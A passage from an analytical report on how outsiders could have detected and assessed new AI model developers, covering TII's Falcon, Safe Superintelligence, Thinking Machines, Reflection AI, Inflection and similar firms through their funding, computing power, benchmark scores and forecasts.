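TII rented the chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 7 June, nearly two weeks after Falcon 40B came out, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Falcon large language model and partnership with Persistent Systems* (2023) reported that AWS had announced its part in the model. As with Mistral's rented chips, satellite images would not have helped outsiders detect the training run. Even the engineers could not track which machines they were using, because AWS gave them a new, anonymous set of servers each time they restarted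 the run.

### RefinedWeb

TII was more open about its data. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, June 2023) described how its team extracted 5 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, the free web archive that DeepSeek also used. The team published 600 billion of those tokens for anyone to download.

The method removed nearly 90% of the original documents. The researchers first excluded pages on 4.6 million unwanted domains and pages whose addresses suggested adult content. They extracted the main text from the rest, leaving out menus and advertisements, and kept only what was in English. Simple rules then removed spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as counts of "likes". Finally, the researchers deleted near-identical documents and any long passages that appeared word for word elsewhere.

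Penedo and colleagues found that models trained only on their filtered web text did better than models trained on The Pile, a popular collection that includes books, technical papers and other hand-picked sources. Most developers at the time believed that a good model needed such sources as well as web text. Falcon 40B used some other material, but 820 billion of its trillion tokens came from RefinedWeb, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

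The paper came out too late for anyone to learn of Falcon 40B from it in advance, but a careful reader could have predicted the size of TII's next model and the amount of its training data. Penedo and colleagues wrote that they had designed the method for models of 40 to 200 billion parameters, and that a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion, would need at least 3.5 trillion tokens. Three months later TII released a model with 180 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

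Five of the paper's nine authors, including Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier, gave LightOn as their employer. The Falcon paper of November lists the same five under TII alone, so someone who read only that paper would have thought an in-house team built Falcon.

### What outsiders could see, and what they wrote

The Abu Dhabi government set up and funded TII, so there was no funding round for the press to report and TII had no reason to file a form like the one xAI filed. The best financial evidence was in the accounts of TII's French contractor, but the document that explained those accounts came out a year after Falcon 180B.

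Official announcements partly made up for this. In April 2022 TII volunteered the size of its model, the number and type of its chips and its partner's name, which is more than xAI disclosed before its first release. TII wanted the attention, since one of its stated aims was to build Abu Dhabi's reputation in AI.

Neither of the foreign articles on Noor treated it as a step towards a frontier model. MultiLingual's *NOOR, the new largest NLP model for the Arabic language* presented it as a milestone for Arabic, while Analytics Drift said it would help the Arab world to digitise in a market dominated by English and Chinese. That was reasonable, since GPT-3 was nearly two years older than Noor and had more than seventeen times as many parameters. Two trade articles can't establish that nobody suspected Noor would lead to a frontier model, and specialists who knew LightOn's staff may well have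 done.

### How close Falcon came to the frontier

On 1 June 2023 TII announced that Falcon 40B ranked first, ahead of Meta's LLaMA, on the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The press release's title, *UAE's Falcon 40B, World's Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute* (TII, 2023), was misleading because the leaderboard covered only open models and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Falcon 40B soon lost its lead among open models to Meta's Llama 2, which was released in July and scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Falcon 40B's 57.0%.

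Falcon 180B was a much more serious contender. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. They compared it with several rivals, using scores that the rivals' developers had mostly reported themselves:

| Test | Falcon 180B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.5 |
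| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 89.0 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 35.4 | 30.5 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

The case for third place relies on a set of older language tasks, on which Falcon 180B averaged 77.1 and PaLM 2 Large 77.5. Falcon 180B matched GPT-3.5 on general knowledge but was much worse at writing code. The comparisons leave out Anthropic's Claude and mostly measure how well a model picks the right answer from a list, which is a poor guide to how it handles a conversation. On these figures, Falcon 180B was the best open model in the month of its release by a modest margin, and was clearly behind the best closed model.

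Falcon 180B used about four and a half times as much compute as Llama 2 70B but scored less than two points higher on MMLU. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Almazrouei and colleagues suspected that relying on web pages, with few technical sources, had lowered Falcon's score on that test. They also cited leaks that GPT-4 had used four to five times as much compute as Falcon 180B. If the leaks were accurate, TII was closer to the frontier in compute than in results.

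The model's size put off users as well. It needed at least 320 gigabytes of memory, and *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) argues that this defeats one purpose of an open model, which is to let people run it on their own machines. Mistral 7B, released the same month, fitted on a laptop.

Falcon 180B is a doubtful example of a first competitive model. Kahn (2024) notes in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million* that Falcon models regularly topped Hugging Face's leaderboards, but those leaderboards ranked open models, and the comparison with closed models came from Falcon's own developers.

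### The team leaves

The Falcon paper credits Pannier, Launay and Hesslow with the pre-training. All three had come from LightOn and soon left the project. According to French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week*, several of the group joined Hugging Face in the summer of 2023 and left that autumn to start their own company. The company, Adaptive ML, helps businesses tailor existing models. Five of its six founders had met at LightOn, and the sixth was Olivier Cruchant, an AWS engineer whom the Falcon paper thanks for his support.

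TII thus lost the people who had led its largest training run at about the time it released the resulting model. It kept its funding, its remaining researchers and the published methods, and it went on releasing models, including Falcon-Arabic in 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model built on its Falcon 3 series. Falcon-Arabic does better than other Arabic models of its size and some larger ones, according to *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*. That is a useful result, but it is much closer to Noor's original purpose than to competing with OpenAI. At Davos in January 2026, the institute announced a centre for frontier technologies in partnership with the World Economic Forum, according to Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'*.

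### Reading official announcements

A government's announcements are good evidence of what it wants, but much weaker evidence of what its programme can do. ATRC declares in its own profile that "capability is sovereignty", and a state that believes this may keep funding models long after private investors would have given up. TII's announcements could have led a reader to either overestimate or underestimate what its programme could do.

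In December 2021 TII advertised "exascale" computing, meaning at least 10^18 operations a second, and LightOn's chief executive spoke of the industrialisation of artificial general intelligence. TII reached exascale within two years, as the 4,096 chips used to train Falcon 180B had a combined peak of about 1.3 × 10^18 operations a second, at least in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. Supercomputer rankings use more demanding arithmetic. But when Noor appeared four months after the advertisement, a sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the whole project as publicity, because the 128 chips used to train it had a combined peak of about 4 × 10^16 operations a second, a twenty-fifth of exascale.

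The partner's name and the chip count were more useful than the claims about rank and scale. The name led to people with a published record, and the chip count showed how small the effort still was in 2022. TII did not announce in advance that it would go from 128 chips to 4,096. It could add the chips by extending a cloud contract, without a new building or a vote by investors, and the first people outside Abu Dhabi to know were probably at AWS and LightOn.

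## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

TII disclosed the size of its first language model and the number of chips it had used. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has disclosed nothing comparable in more than two years, although it has raised about $8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI also raised billions of dollars before they had models of their own, but both released one in 2026. Readers of the business press could have identified all three companies as entrants long before then, but the companies' funding was a much poorer guide to when a model would appear and how good it would be.

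### A company with no interim products

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom. He left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other board members briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 19 June he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted the next day that the founders had not explained how they would pay for the work or earn their investors a return.

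In the founding statement on its website, SSI said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. It ruled out "product cycles" and promised a small team in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. SSI therefore made its ambition public from its first day, unlike High-Flyer. But a company without interim products has no customers to talk to reporters and no test scores to advertise. SSI has not published papers either.

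SSI's team is still small, at roughly 50 people according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a page by the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which compares SSI with five other new developers, could publicly verify only two of SSI's staff as former senior staff of the three leading developers. Someone tracking job changes would have had few moves to find after the first announcement.

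### The first $3 billion

SSI announced its first funding round, of $1 billion, on 4 September 2024. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. As of December 2025, the company's page of notices, *Updates* (2025), still did not mention this second round. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* relied on one unnamed person to report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Nvidia were among the investors. SSI, Alphabet and Nvidia all refused to comment on the terms, according to Neowin's *Nvidia and Google back Sutskever's quest for artificial superintelligence*.

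The sums were large enough for a frontier-scale training run. At $3.00 per chip-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume, $1 billion would rent about 38,000 H100s for a year, and these could pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in ninety days. But *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that SSI mainly used Google's TPUs before 2026. An analyst tracing Nvidia's sales would therefore have missed most of SSI's computing power, and one looking at Google's data centres would have seen no sign of SSI.

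Gross left on 29 June 2025 to join Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors that the technical team continued to report to him. Gross had therefore probably not been running the research, and his departure after a year may not have been a sign of trouble. Sutskever also wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." Gross predicted "miracles", according to CTech's *I expect miracles*, though departing founders seldom criticise the companies they helped start.

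### What Sutskever told an interviewer

The fullest public account of SSI's thinking is Ilya Sutskever's long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. FutureSearch's timeline wrongly dates it to July 2026, the month of SSI's deal with Nvidia. A forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), gives the release date as 25 November 2025, and The Decoder (2025) reported on the interview a day later. Sutskever also put SSI's funding at $3 billion, which excludes the Nvidia money. The wrong date makes remarks from eight months before the deal look like preparation for a launch.

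Sutskever argued that SSI had nearly as much computing power for research as its larger rivals, because they use much of theirs to serve customers and develop product features. Dwarkesh Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised. Sutskever replied that the big companies divide their computing power among many projects, and that testing a new idea takes less of it than building the best possible system. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and the researchers who invented the transformer, the network design behind most language models, used no more than 64 for any experiment. These examples support his point about testing ideas, but they don't show that SSI could build a frontier model without much more computing power.

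He declined to describe SSI's method but was fairly open about the problem it addresses. He thinks current models learn much less efficiently than people do. He imagined a system that, like a bright 15-year-old, knows little at first and learns each job after its release. Researchers call this ability *continual learning*.

When asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". He had come to think that people need to see powerful AI to understand it, and said he would release even a superintelligence gradually. This left more room for an early release than the founding statement had, but he did not commit the company to one or give a date.

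### The Nvidia partnership

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership. SSI would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI systems, and increase its computing power by "an order of magnitude". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected to do this within twelve months. The announcement did not state the amount invested. *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (eWeek, 2026) attributes the usual figure of $5 billion to press reports, so the $8 billion total is also partly an estimate.

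Nvidia wrote that it had invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Some reporters overstated what Nvidia had announced. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says Nvidia reported that SSI had reached significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions only a "new research direction" and gives no results. In its reasoning about SSI, FutureSearch treats Nvidia's praise as an endorsement from a commercial partner, not an independent assessment of a model. This is the right reading because, although Nvidia must have liked what it saw, it was also winning a customer from Google.

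Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let the company scale it up. This suggests that in July 2026 SSI had results from smaller experiments but had not yet tried its method at the scale it wanted.

### The August 2026 rumour

A few days later, SSI was rumoured to be about to release its first model. The rumour began in early August, when Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to launch the model that month. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) lists Atreides among SSI's investors, so Baker was in a position to know something about its plans, but he also stood to gain from excitement about the company.

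On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year, but did not name the developer. The same day Andrew Curran, an AI news commentator, passed on what he called unverified talk of a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the leading group. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, combined these hints with Baker's remark the next morning and concluded that they pointed to Sutskever.

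By that evening, Globes was reporting a launch "by early next week". It also cited a post by a University of Toronto researcher who claimed to have used a model from an unnamed, secretive company, and unnamed experts who said SSI's model could update its own weights while reading a document.

The apparent agreement among sources was weak evidence. Casado, Curran and the Toronto researcher had not named SSI, and readers could connect their hints to the company because Baker had already predicted a launch. The experts in the Globes article discussed SSI, but they were anonymous and may have been repeating the same rumour. The technical details were also weak evidence, since Sutskever had talked about continual learning on a popular podcast nine months earlier and anyone inventing a rumour about SSI would have chosen that subject. The timing raised further doubt because SSI had only just arranged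 for the computer on which it wanted to scale up its research, so a model ready in August would have had to be built with its older and much smaller supply of chips.

No launch followed in August, and none had been reported by early December. Baker may have misunderstood what he heard, or SSI may have changed its plans. SSI remains a censored case more than twenty-nine months after its founding.

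### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with several others from OpenAI. In July, still without a product, it closed a $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation. The round was about eighteen times the size of Mistral's record seed round two years earlier.

Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, helps developers fine-tune open models (adapt them with further training). It showed that the company could manage large training jobs for other people. But Tinker worked with models that other companies had built, so an observer might equally have concluded that Murati had decided to sell tools instead of competing with OpenAI.

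According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, the company had not completed a further funding round at a valuation of around $50 billion by the end of 2025, and several key employees left. Some went to Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026 the company announced an agreement with Nvidia to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, according to FutureSearch's explanation of its computing estimates. That is more than six times the 150 megawatts that xAI requested for its first Memphis cluster. The agreement was the most impressive hardware signal before the company's first models, but deployment was to begin only in early 2027, too late for the machines to train those models.

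In May 2026 Thinking Machines published a research preview of an "interaction model". It takes in sound, video and text in 200-millisecond slices and produces output at the same pace, so it can interrupt a user or speak while the user is speaking. The model has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It responded in 0.40 seconds in the company's comparison, against at least 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's equivalent. However, it scored lower than the slower, more deliberate version of OpenAI's model on a test of intelligence and instruction-following.

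Two months later, on 15 July, the company released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters and open weights. The Decoder calls the interaction model the company's first, while Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, says Inkling was the first. Inkling is more plausibly the first general-purpose model, because the earlier one specialised in live conversation. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used text generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of training.

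Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 41 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Inkling ranked thirteenth among roughly a hundred models, which was respectable for a first model, but it was about 20 points behind the leaders and not competitive with them. The company had released a model despite losing staff and failing to complete a funding round, but its founders' experience at OpenAI had not been enough to bring it to the frontier in seventeen months.

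### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in early 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. They spent a year building coding software in private, then launched publicly in March 2025 with $130 million. Their first product, Asimov, helped engineers understand large codebases, but the launch version ran on other companies' models, according to the notes to Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*. Users therefore couldn't judge from Asimov how well Reflection could train a model.

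Reflection became much easier to identify as an entrant on 9 October 2025, when it announced a $2 billion round. In a statement quoted by Dataconomy, it said it had built a platform for training very large mixture-of-experts models "at frontier scale". It also promised to publish its models' weights. In March 2026 it raised about $2.5 billion more at a valuation of $27.5 billion, including the new money, which brought its total raised to about $4.63 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. FutureSearch notes that the March round got so little coverage that Wikipedia still listed the previous round as the latest.

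Its staff grew from roughly 60 in the autumn of 2025 to about 230 in July 2026. In May 2026, five months before it had its own model to offer, it signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy covering 17 national laboratories. The US government did not need a register of chip buyers to find out about the company, and neither did the French government with Mistral.

Reflection's training computer was harder to see. From June 2026 it rented capacity for about $150 million a month on SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus, the second Memphis site that xAI had developed. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, that sum would rent between 68,000 and 137,000 H100s. Reflection used newer chips, which are faster and more expensive. But in 90 days, even 68,000 H100s could perform about twice as many operations as California's threshold. Environmental lawyers,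 journalists and neighbours had watched Colossus 2 more closely than almost any other AI site, but someone who counted its chips from photographs would naturally have assumed they were all xAI's.

Reflection also publicly missed its first target, a model in early 2026, and from February promised one "later this year". In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for the main model's release was 25 January 2027, with an 80% range starting on 15 October 2026. Reflection published Beam 1.0, with 501 billion parameters, on 16 October. FutureSearch had doubted that anyone could complete pre-training and post-training in one quarter on a computer that came online in June. Reflection took about four and a half months, unless it had begun the work elsewhere.

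Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' index and ranked tenth among open models. At the time, the best open model had 46, and fifth place overall required 54. Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, had scored 41 on an earlier version of the index, but gets about 25 on the new scale. Beam 1.0 was therefore probably a little better than Inkling, but both were clearly below the frontier.

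### FutureSearch's forecasts

In August 2026, FutureSearch published forecasts of when these three companies, and three younger ones, will have a frontier model. It has since updated the forecasts. The figures in brackets show the range around each median, apparently the 10th to 90th percentile.

| Developer | Leading founder | Money raised | Computing capacity at the end of 2028, in gigawatts | First frontier model |
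|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | over $2 billion | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
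| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | first round not closed | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

FutureSearch bases its computing estimates on announced contracts, then adjusts them for what each company can afford. Thinking Machines has a contract for at least a gigawatt, but FutureSearch puts its median slightly below that because the company would need much more money to build it all. AMI Labs had disclosed no contract of a stated size by mid-October. FutureSearch notes that even the highest median is about a tenth of what OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centres.

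The late dates partly reflect a strict definition. FutureSearch requires a company that releases models to place in the top five of a recognised index. In August 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places, so a newcomer could have had the third-best model range in the world and still failed to qualify. A month after Mistral Large was released, at least six models ranked above it in the Chatbot Arena ratings, so it would have failed too. A looser definition would make most of these dates earlier, but it is hard to tell by how much.

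SSI may never release a model to be ranked, so FutureSearch also accepts credible reporting and independent expert opinion that an unreleased model is as good as the frontier. April 2031 is therefore a forecast of when outsiders will recognise that SSI has a frontier model, which could be years after SSI builds one. The estimate is also not very stable, since FutureSearch's reasoning from August gave a median of early 2029.

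A separate forecast covers whether SSI will publicly release or announce anything in 2026. FutureSearch put the chance at 38% in August, soon after Baker's remark, and cut it to 8% in the autumn. Some of that fall came from there being less of the year left. If the 38% had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, it would have fallen to between 20% and 25% by mid-October with no other news. The rest of the fall came because FutureSearch lost faith in the rumour and gave more weight to SSI's twenty-eight months of silence. For the period to the end of 2028, FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI shows the public nothing, 30% that it starts with a paper or demonstration, and 21% that it starts with a model people can use online.

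### Slow progress or hidden progress

SSI would look much the same from outside if its research had stalled or if it had made a great discovery. In both cases there would be no product, no paper and an occasional confident remark from Sutskever. Probability theory makes clear why the silence tells an outsider so little:

odds of hidden progress after silence = odds before × (chance of silence with good progress ÷ chance of silence with poor progress)

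Suppose an outsider initially thinks a company's research is equally likely to be going well or badly. An ordinary start-up with a very good model would want to sell it, so the chance of silence might be 20% if its research is going well and 90% if it is going badly. Silence would then lower the probability that the research is going well from 50% to about 18%. SSI has a policy of saying nothing, so its chances of silence might be 90% and 95%, and its silence would lower the probability only to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but outsiders really can learn less from SSI's silence than from Reflection's. They learned that Reflection was late when it missed its target of early 2026, whereas SSI has never published a target it could miss.

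SSI's silence may be becoming slightly stronger evidence that it has not yet succeeded. Sutskever now argues that people should see powerful AI, so a success at SSI is somewhat more likely to lead to a demonstration than before. Globes also reported that some investors were believed to be pressing him for signs of a product. But a company may have a working model and good reasons to wait, as Anthropic says it did when it kept Claude private for most of a year in 2022.

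Independent tests like those of Anthropic's unreleased model in 2022 would best distinguish between the two explanations, but SSI would have to agree to them. Former employees are another possible source of evidence, particularly if several researchers left for direct competitors within a short time. Such departures would need careful interpretation, since Thinking Machines lost key people and still released two models within the next seven months.

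SSI's next purchases may be easier to observe. The Vera Rubin deal shows that SSI wanted to try its research at a larger scale, but a company might do that either because small experiments went well or because it had run out of better ideas. A second, much larger order placed after SSI had seen the results would be stronger evidence of success, especially if investors who don't sell chips funded it. SSI expects to have its tenfold increase in computing power by about July 2027, so such an order is unlikely before then.

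## Inflection AI and other funded developers that fell behind

Inflection AI, like Safe Superintelligence, raised money on its founders' reputations, but it disclosed much more about its work. It launched a chatbot fourteen months after its founding, published its models' test scores and announced how many chips it was installing. In the summer of 2023 it looked better equipped than xAI. Less than nine months later, most of its staff had left for Microsoft and it had stopped trying to build the best models.

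### From a filing to a chatbot

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, who became its chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. They described it as a consumer products company. According to The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others for generative AI* (2022, later updated), the company had reportedly recruited Heinrich Küttler from Meta and two former Google Brain researchers, Maarten Bosma and Rewon Child, by mid-May.

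That month a filing with the SEC showed that Inflection had raised $225 million. NBC Connecticut reported that the investors were unknown, and it expected much of the money to go to salaries for AI experts. The filing gave early notice of Inflection because it appeared about a year before the company's chatbot, whereas xAI's equivalent form appeared a month after its first model. Inflection named the investors only in June 2023. They included Microsoft, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and knew Suleyman's and Simonyan's abilities better than almost anyone.

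Some competitors had noticed Inflection by then. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined internal industry documents for *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). One company, whose name the regulator removed, had listed Inflection alongside Adept, Anthropic, Character.AI, Midjourney and Stability. A few of its documents from between late 2022 and mid-2023 mentioned Inflection as a potential rival in building artificial general intelligence. This well-informed competitor had grouped Inflection with Anthropic, which went on to lead the industry.

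Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot, in May 2023. The company designed it to be a supportive companion more than a tool for work.

### The cluster and the models

In June 2023 Inflection AI announced another $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Gates, Hoffman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which brought its total to $1.525 billion. It was working with Nvidia and CoreWeave to build a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which it called the largest AI cluster in the world. Suleyman said most of the new money would pay for the cluster, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. The chips alone would have cost about $620 million at $28,000 each.

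The cluster was still mostly a plan. Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* put it at just over 3,500 of the planned 22,000 chips that summer. Inflection and its partners had already run these chips in MLPerf, an industry speed test, and recorded the fastest time for training a large language model. At 40% of peak speed, all 22,000 would have taken about 133 days to perform the 10^26 operations in California's threshold.

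Inflection announced three models in nine months:

| Model | Announced | Training compute | Inflection's own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | about 4% of GPT-4's | 72.7% on MMLU (GPT-3.5: 70.0%; GPT-4: 86.4%) |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | about 10^25 FLOP | best on MMLU of the models compared, except GPT-4 |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | 40% of GPT-4's | over 94% of GPT-4's average score |

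Inflection AI's *Inflection-1* (2023), a seven-page memo on the model behind Pi, does not disclose the model's design or training data. It reports that the model was worse than GPT-3.5 at writing code (35.4% against 48.1% on HumanEval). Inflection had not tried to improve the model's coding because its products didn't need it.

Inflection-2 was a much larger effort, using about three times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3 did a year later. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) called it the second most capable language model in the world and reported that Inflection had trained it on 5,000 H100s. Training would have taken about two months if the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, though Inflection's use of 8-bit arithmetic may have shortened it. Techzine wrote that the company had 22,000 H100s at its disposal, but Inflection said in its announcement only that it looked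 forward to using the full cluster for later models.

In March 2024 Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) claimed performance close to GPT-4's for 40% of the training compute. OpenAI had never disclosed GPT-4's compute, so that percentage must have relied on somebody's estimate. Using Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the same as Inflection-2. The percentage puzzled the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), but he wrote the day after Inflection's claim that, if the results held up, Inflection had joined Anthropic, Google and Mistral in matching GPT-4, which nobody had done a month earlier.

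Inflection reported all of these scores itself, so they do not establish that Inflection-2.5 was a first competitive model. The CMA accepted that Pi was broadly comparable to many rivals in general ability. One competitor told the CMA that Inflection's scores were close to those of the leading chatbots but that it had released only a limited set of them.

### Microsoft hires the team

Eleven days after Willison's post, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Robison (2024), writing in Fortune the same day, reported that the news had stunned the industry and called the deal a "non-acquisition". Microsoft was already an investor in Inflection, its cloud supplier and one of its lenders. It was also OpenAI's main backer.

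Microsoft got nearly everything it wanted from Inflection without buying the company. It offered the staff jobs, then paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which left Inflection free to keep using and selling it. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring in return for a separate payment. Microsoft also extended its line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the departing engineers for a time. It told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

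Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) attributes the $650 million figure to an unnamed person familiar with the deal. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reports that about $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, investors were to receive $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had invested and keep their shares.

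In September 2024 the CMA ruled that the arrangement counted as a merger. It reasoned that a team's know-how is central to any business that develops models, so hiring a whole team may be enough to give the regulator jurisdiction. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. The European Commission also started to investigate but stopped after the EU's highest court ruled in another case, Illumina/Grail, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval*.

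Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White. In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company announced that it would focus on adapting models for business customers. Verdict reported that it also tried to dispose of some of its computing power. A year later, White was focusing on practical business uses and much less on superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

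### Adept, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha

Two more American start-ups made similar deals within five months. Adept's founders included David Luan, a former vice president of OpenAI, and two of the researchers who introduced the transformer. It raised $415 million in 2022 and 2023 to build a model that could operate any software on a person's behalf. It demonstrated an early version, ACT-1, in September 2022, and a year later published two small open models, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of his team and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money for training models.

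Character.AI had a large audience as well as a strong team. Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found it. They aimed to give everyone a personalised superintelligence, and trained their own models for an app in which people talk to invented characters. The app opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and in March 2023 the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and some of their researchers, and licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff but began to rely more on other developers' models.

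Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, dropped out of frontier development without selling its team. Jonas Andrulis co-founded the company in 2019, and it trained a family of models called Luminous for European companies and governments. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, but much of that was research money and other commitments, and less than half paid for shares. In September 2024, a month after the company released a small model with 7 billion parameters, Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough to make a business. Aleph Alpha switched to software that helps customers use AI, including other developers' models. Neither Inflection nor any of these companies had a model among the leaders in 2026.

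### Inflection and xAI in July 2023

xAI introduced itself to the public on 12 July 2023, two weeks after Inflection's second funding round. An outsider could have compared them as follows:

| Signal | Inflection | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Founded in March 2022 | Registered in March 2023 |
| Team | A DeepMind co-founder; staff from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta | Musk and eleven others, mostly from Google or DeepMind |
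| Money | $1.525 billion raised | No amount disclosed |
| Chips | Over 3,500 H100s running, 22,000 planned | About 10,000 of unknown type, reportedly bought for Twitter |
| Data | Undisclosed | Public posts on X |
| Model | Inflection-1 | None |
| Product | Pi | None |
| Stated aim | A personal AI for everyone | Understanding the universe and competing with OpenAI |

The teams were about equally impressive. Inflection was ahead on money, confirmed chips and products, while xAI's clearest advantage was its access to X. Anyone asked that month which of the two would still be a frontier developer in 2026 could reasonably have chosen Inflection.

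Inflection announced its second model seventeen days after xAI released Grok, and reported that the new model performed better than Grok. In December 2023, xAI disclosed in a filing that it planned to raise $1 billion, still less than Inflection had already raised. Inflection fell behind xAI only in the spring of 2024, when Inflection lost its team in March and xAI raised $6 billion in May.

### What made the difference

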